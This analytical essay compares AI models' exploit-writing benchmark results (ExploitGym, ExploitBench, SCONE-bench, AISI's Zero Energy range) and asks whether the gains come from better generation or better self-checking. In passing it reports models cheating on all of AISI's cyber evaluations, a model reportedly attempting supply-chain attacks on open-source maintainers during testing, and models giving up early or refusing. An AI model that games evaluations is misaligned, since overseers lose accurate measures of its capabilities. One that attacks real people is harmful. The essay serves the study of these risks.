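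If models could judge whether a flaw is real and how serious it is as well as the outside firms can, most of the reviewing could become unnecessary. This would help defenders more than attackers, because maintainers have to examine every credible report or risk leaving their users exposed to a real flaw. An attacker doesn't need anyone to agree on a flaw's severity, and can discard many doubtful leads as long as one works.

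## Turning software flaws into exploits

Exploit writing is the hardest test of the claim that models improved mainly at checking their answers. Running an exploit shows whether it gives unauthorised access. This check is the same for old and new models, so being better at checking finished answers should give newer models almost no advantage. Yet Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even with most defences switched off, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, builds complete attacks on some of the world's most widely used software.

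### How evaluators score an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) hides a flag on every target. The system generates a new flag each time and stores it where the model can read it only by running code it has no permission to run. A correct flag therefore proves that an attack worked, but the model may have used a different flaw from the one the researchers supplied, so an AI judge reads the record of each successful attempt to check which flaw it used. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts on 58 attempts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and was too lenient on the other two.

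*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests AI models on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides the route from a flaw to full control of the engine into 16 capabilities, and a program checks for each one without a human or AI judge. For the most serious capabilities, the program repeats the check under randomised conditions so that an exploit can't pass by reusing a value from an earlier run. Partial scores show how far each model got before it failed.

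SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, measures how much money a model can take from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and use it to take the funds in a local simulation. The score is what those funds were worth on the day the contract was robbed in real life.

A model can submit a correct flag without completing the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitBench scans the records for cheating as a backstop, and ExploitGym's judges look for attempts that merely reproduce a known public exploit.

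### The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The best-known comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and Mozilla fixed in version 148. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, the model receives 50 categories of crash and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, and must run unauthorised code. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a benchmark with five attempts per category, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts. In another 29 it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards a full exploit.

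Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the test imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but left out the sandbox that confines a page's code and the browser's other extra defences. An exploit that works in this test wouldn't necessarily work against an ordinary user's browser. The comparison between the models is also somewhat imprecise, because the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from earlier and less controlled testing.

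In almost every successful run, Mythos Preview picked out the same two bugs as the most promising, whichever crash it started from. The 181 successes therefore mostly show how reliably the model could exploit a few weak points. Opus 4.6 also produced working exploits, but very rarely. If "several hundred" means 300, its success rate was about 0.7%, and roughly 190 independent attempts would give it a 72% chance of at least one working exploit, the same as a single attempt by Mythos Preview. This fits the strong version of the claim, that enough attempts and an accurate outside signal will bring an older model close to a newer one.

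The ExploitBench results fit that prediction much less well. All the models used the same agent software and had up to 300 turns per attempt. They made three attempts at each flaw under normal conditions, and three more with automatic messages telling them to continue if they stopped early or to finish if they were running out of turns. Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to run unauthorised code under normal conditions, and 21 across both conditions. No other model ran unauthorised code in this set-up, though one did so through two flaws when using its developer's own agent software.

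In total, Opus 4.6 made 246 attempts without a success, so its average success rate was probably below about 1.2%. It might still have succeeded with thousands of attempts, but nobody has reported such a test.

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model had up to two hours for a single attempt at exploiting each flaw, with standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

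Carlini and colleagues also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step only once. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

| Test and measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
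| ExploitBench: flaws used to run unauthorised code | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym: supplied flaw exploited | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitGym: flag captured through any flaw | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 |
| ExploitGym: supplied flaw exploited with defences on | 0 | 45 |
| Open-source programs: complete control | 0 | 10 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all models in ExploitGym received the same prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic ran the trials of both models, and only the more lenient judge scored them. These differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gain. The number of captured flags, which doesn't depend on a judge, still rose sixfold.

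On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next-best model. The test used 12 real exploits from after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered them. The score uses each model's best result from eight attempts, so the lead is a difference in coverage, which the better-generation explanation predicts. However, much of the lead comes from two contracts. Only one other model solved the first, and no other model solved the second.

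### What a shared check can and can't explain

The models in ExploitBench used the same software and faced the same external check, and this was very nearly true in ExploitGym. Neither the check nor the choice among finished exploits can therefore explain much of the jump. The remaining explanations are better generation, better judgement of the many smaller steps within an attempt, or both.

The scores can't distinguish between these two explanations. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and an old model gets each one right 60% of the time and never notices a mistake. It finishes 0.6% of its attempts. A new model that also never notices a mistake, but gets each step right 97% of the time, finishes 74%. Another new model that still gets each step right only 60% of the time finishes 72% if it notices 95% of its mistakes and retries those steps. The two new models would score almost equally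 on a benchmark, although one improved only at producing steps and the other only at checking them.

Some of the checking during an attempt also comes from the target software's responses. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 tested each new capability before building on it, choosing the tests and interpreting the software's responses itself. When a test showed that the supplied input had no useful effect on the version under attack, the model changed its approach. Later, it tried to read the flag directly, failed, and tried another route.

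Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview up to six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Opus 4.6 lacked sustained reasoning. It might have run out of good ideas or kept building on mistakes it hadn't noticed.

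Some models also stopped too soon. Opus 4.7 exploited only seven of the supplied flaws, despite being newer than Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. According to Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they decided a flaw couldn't be exploited. This is the clearest sign in these results that a model's own judgement can limit its success.

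Some of those decisions were probably right, because nobody has shown that every flaw in the benchmark can be exploited. Across all the experiments, agents exploited only 239 of the 898 flaws. Safety training may also have made some models more likely to stop. The researchers had switched off the companies' filters for harmful requests, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks.

Automatic messages in ExploitBench encouraged models to continue, which provides a rough test of whether giving up early was the main problem. Even so, only Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code. This is stronger evidence against lack of persistence as the explanation than against poor checking, because a message to keep going doesn't identify which step is wrong. *ExploitBench* also reports that coaching during an attempt helped some models and hurt others.

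Recognising a dead end is useful only if the model can find a better alternative. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags by exploiting flaws the researchers hadn't supplied, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 this way. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the original one. In a few, it had decided that the original couldn't be exploited and searched for another. Both routes required judgement about which flaw was more promising, but the agent also had to find the new flaw and write an exploit for it.

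The Linux kernel provides very little information after a crash, so a model has to judge its progress with less outside help. If better judgement explained most of the improvement between models, the gains should be especially large there. Two OpenAI models fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to GPT-5.4's one, but fewer than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4 in ordinary programs and in V8. Between the two Anthropic models, the kernel gain doesn't stand out. Successes rose from 1 to 12 there, from 2 to 38 in V8 and from 12 to 107 in ordinary programs. The ratios are unreliable because the starting counts are so low, and kernel exploits are also harder for other reasons, such as timing that the attacker can't fully control.

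Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's improvement at writing exploits to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and Carlini and colleagues add that the same gains made the model better at fixing flaws. Better coding and reasoning would improve how well it generates exploits. But "autonomy" could include noticing that an approach has failed, so Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule out better checking during an attempt. Anthropic also doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of any of the three gains.

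ExploitBench's program determines which of the 16 capabilities a model achieved, so researchers could use its records to compare that with what the model believed at the time. If older models often thought they had a capability when they didn't, poor checking held them back, whereas if they knew they were stuck, they lacked ideas or skill.

### Targets that allow only one try

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led study, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that checking matters a great deal in cybersecurity. Success is often obvious, which makes repeated attempts worthwhile, and the possible profits can justify their cost. In one experiment, 8 GPU-hours raised an agent's success on a set of security challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The tasks themselves showed when the agent had succeeded, so this isn't evidence of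 better self-verification.

Wei and colleagues point out that the value of repeated attempts depends on the target. An attacker can reset some targets, such as a program on their own computer. Other targets retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues measure success on resettable targets by whether any of several attempts works, and on the others by a single attempt.

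A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts on a resettable target, where the result of each attempt shows whether the attack worked. On a target that allows one try, its chance stays at 10% unless it can verify beforehand which of its candidate attacks would work. The distinction isn't always sharp, because someone with an accurate copy of the target may be able to rehearse on it.

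If models had become much better at judging their own attacks, their results on targets that allow only one try should have moved closer to their results on targets that can be reset. The exploit benchmarks can't show whether this happened, because ExploitGym lets an agent reset the target during an attempt and SCONE-bench counts the best of eight attempts. A model's own judgement matters least under these conditions, so much better judgement could still have improved results on one-try targets.

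Better generation would also help with targets that allow only one try, because a model that can carry out a more reliable plan has less need to predict which attempt will succeed. For one V8 flaw, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had discussed the plan it used with someone who had published an exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

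### The record up to December 2026

Scores rose quickly after these comparisons. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

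The drop from 100% to 39.0% may mean that GPT-6 Astra knew something about the older flaws from its training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it drew on such knowledge in a few cases, referring to published instructions. Remembered knowledge helps a model generate exploits without making it better at checking them. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

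Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which are built on real systems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

The UK AI Security Institute published its most demanding test on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range with no deliberately planted route to the goal and stronger defences than The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April. The agents had to take control of the part of the network used for secret research, and a run succeeded if they recovered a particular administrator's secret.

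GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

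- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

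The network was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today. However, AISI expects that better agent software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

Nobody responded to alarms, so a failed experiment was less likely to end a run than it would be in a company with an active security team. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about targets that allow only one try. It does show that the newer models could keep a very long attack on course. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

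AISI's description of how the models worked is the best sign in these tests that checking contributed. The models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, but The Last Ones had a planted route, which may have given models less reason to do original research. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which is generation rather than checking. To attribute the difference to checking, AISI would need to show that GPT-5.6 Sol had equally good ideas but failed to test them or misread the results.

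The comparison between the two successful models is just as hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The newer model may have been quicker to find good ideas or to recognise bad ones.

More attempts might have narrowed the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs would fail 12 times in a row about 54% of the time, so a few failures can't show that it is unable to complete the range. With several hundred runs, AISI could find out whether Sol ever succeeds, as Opus 4.6 did twice with Firefox.
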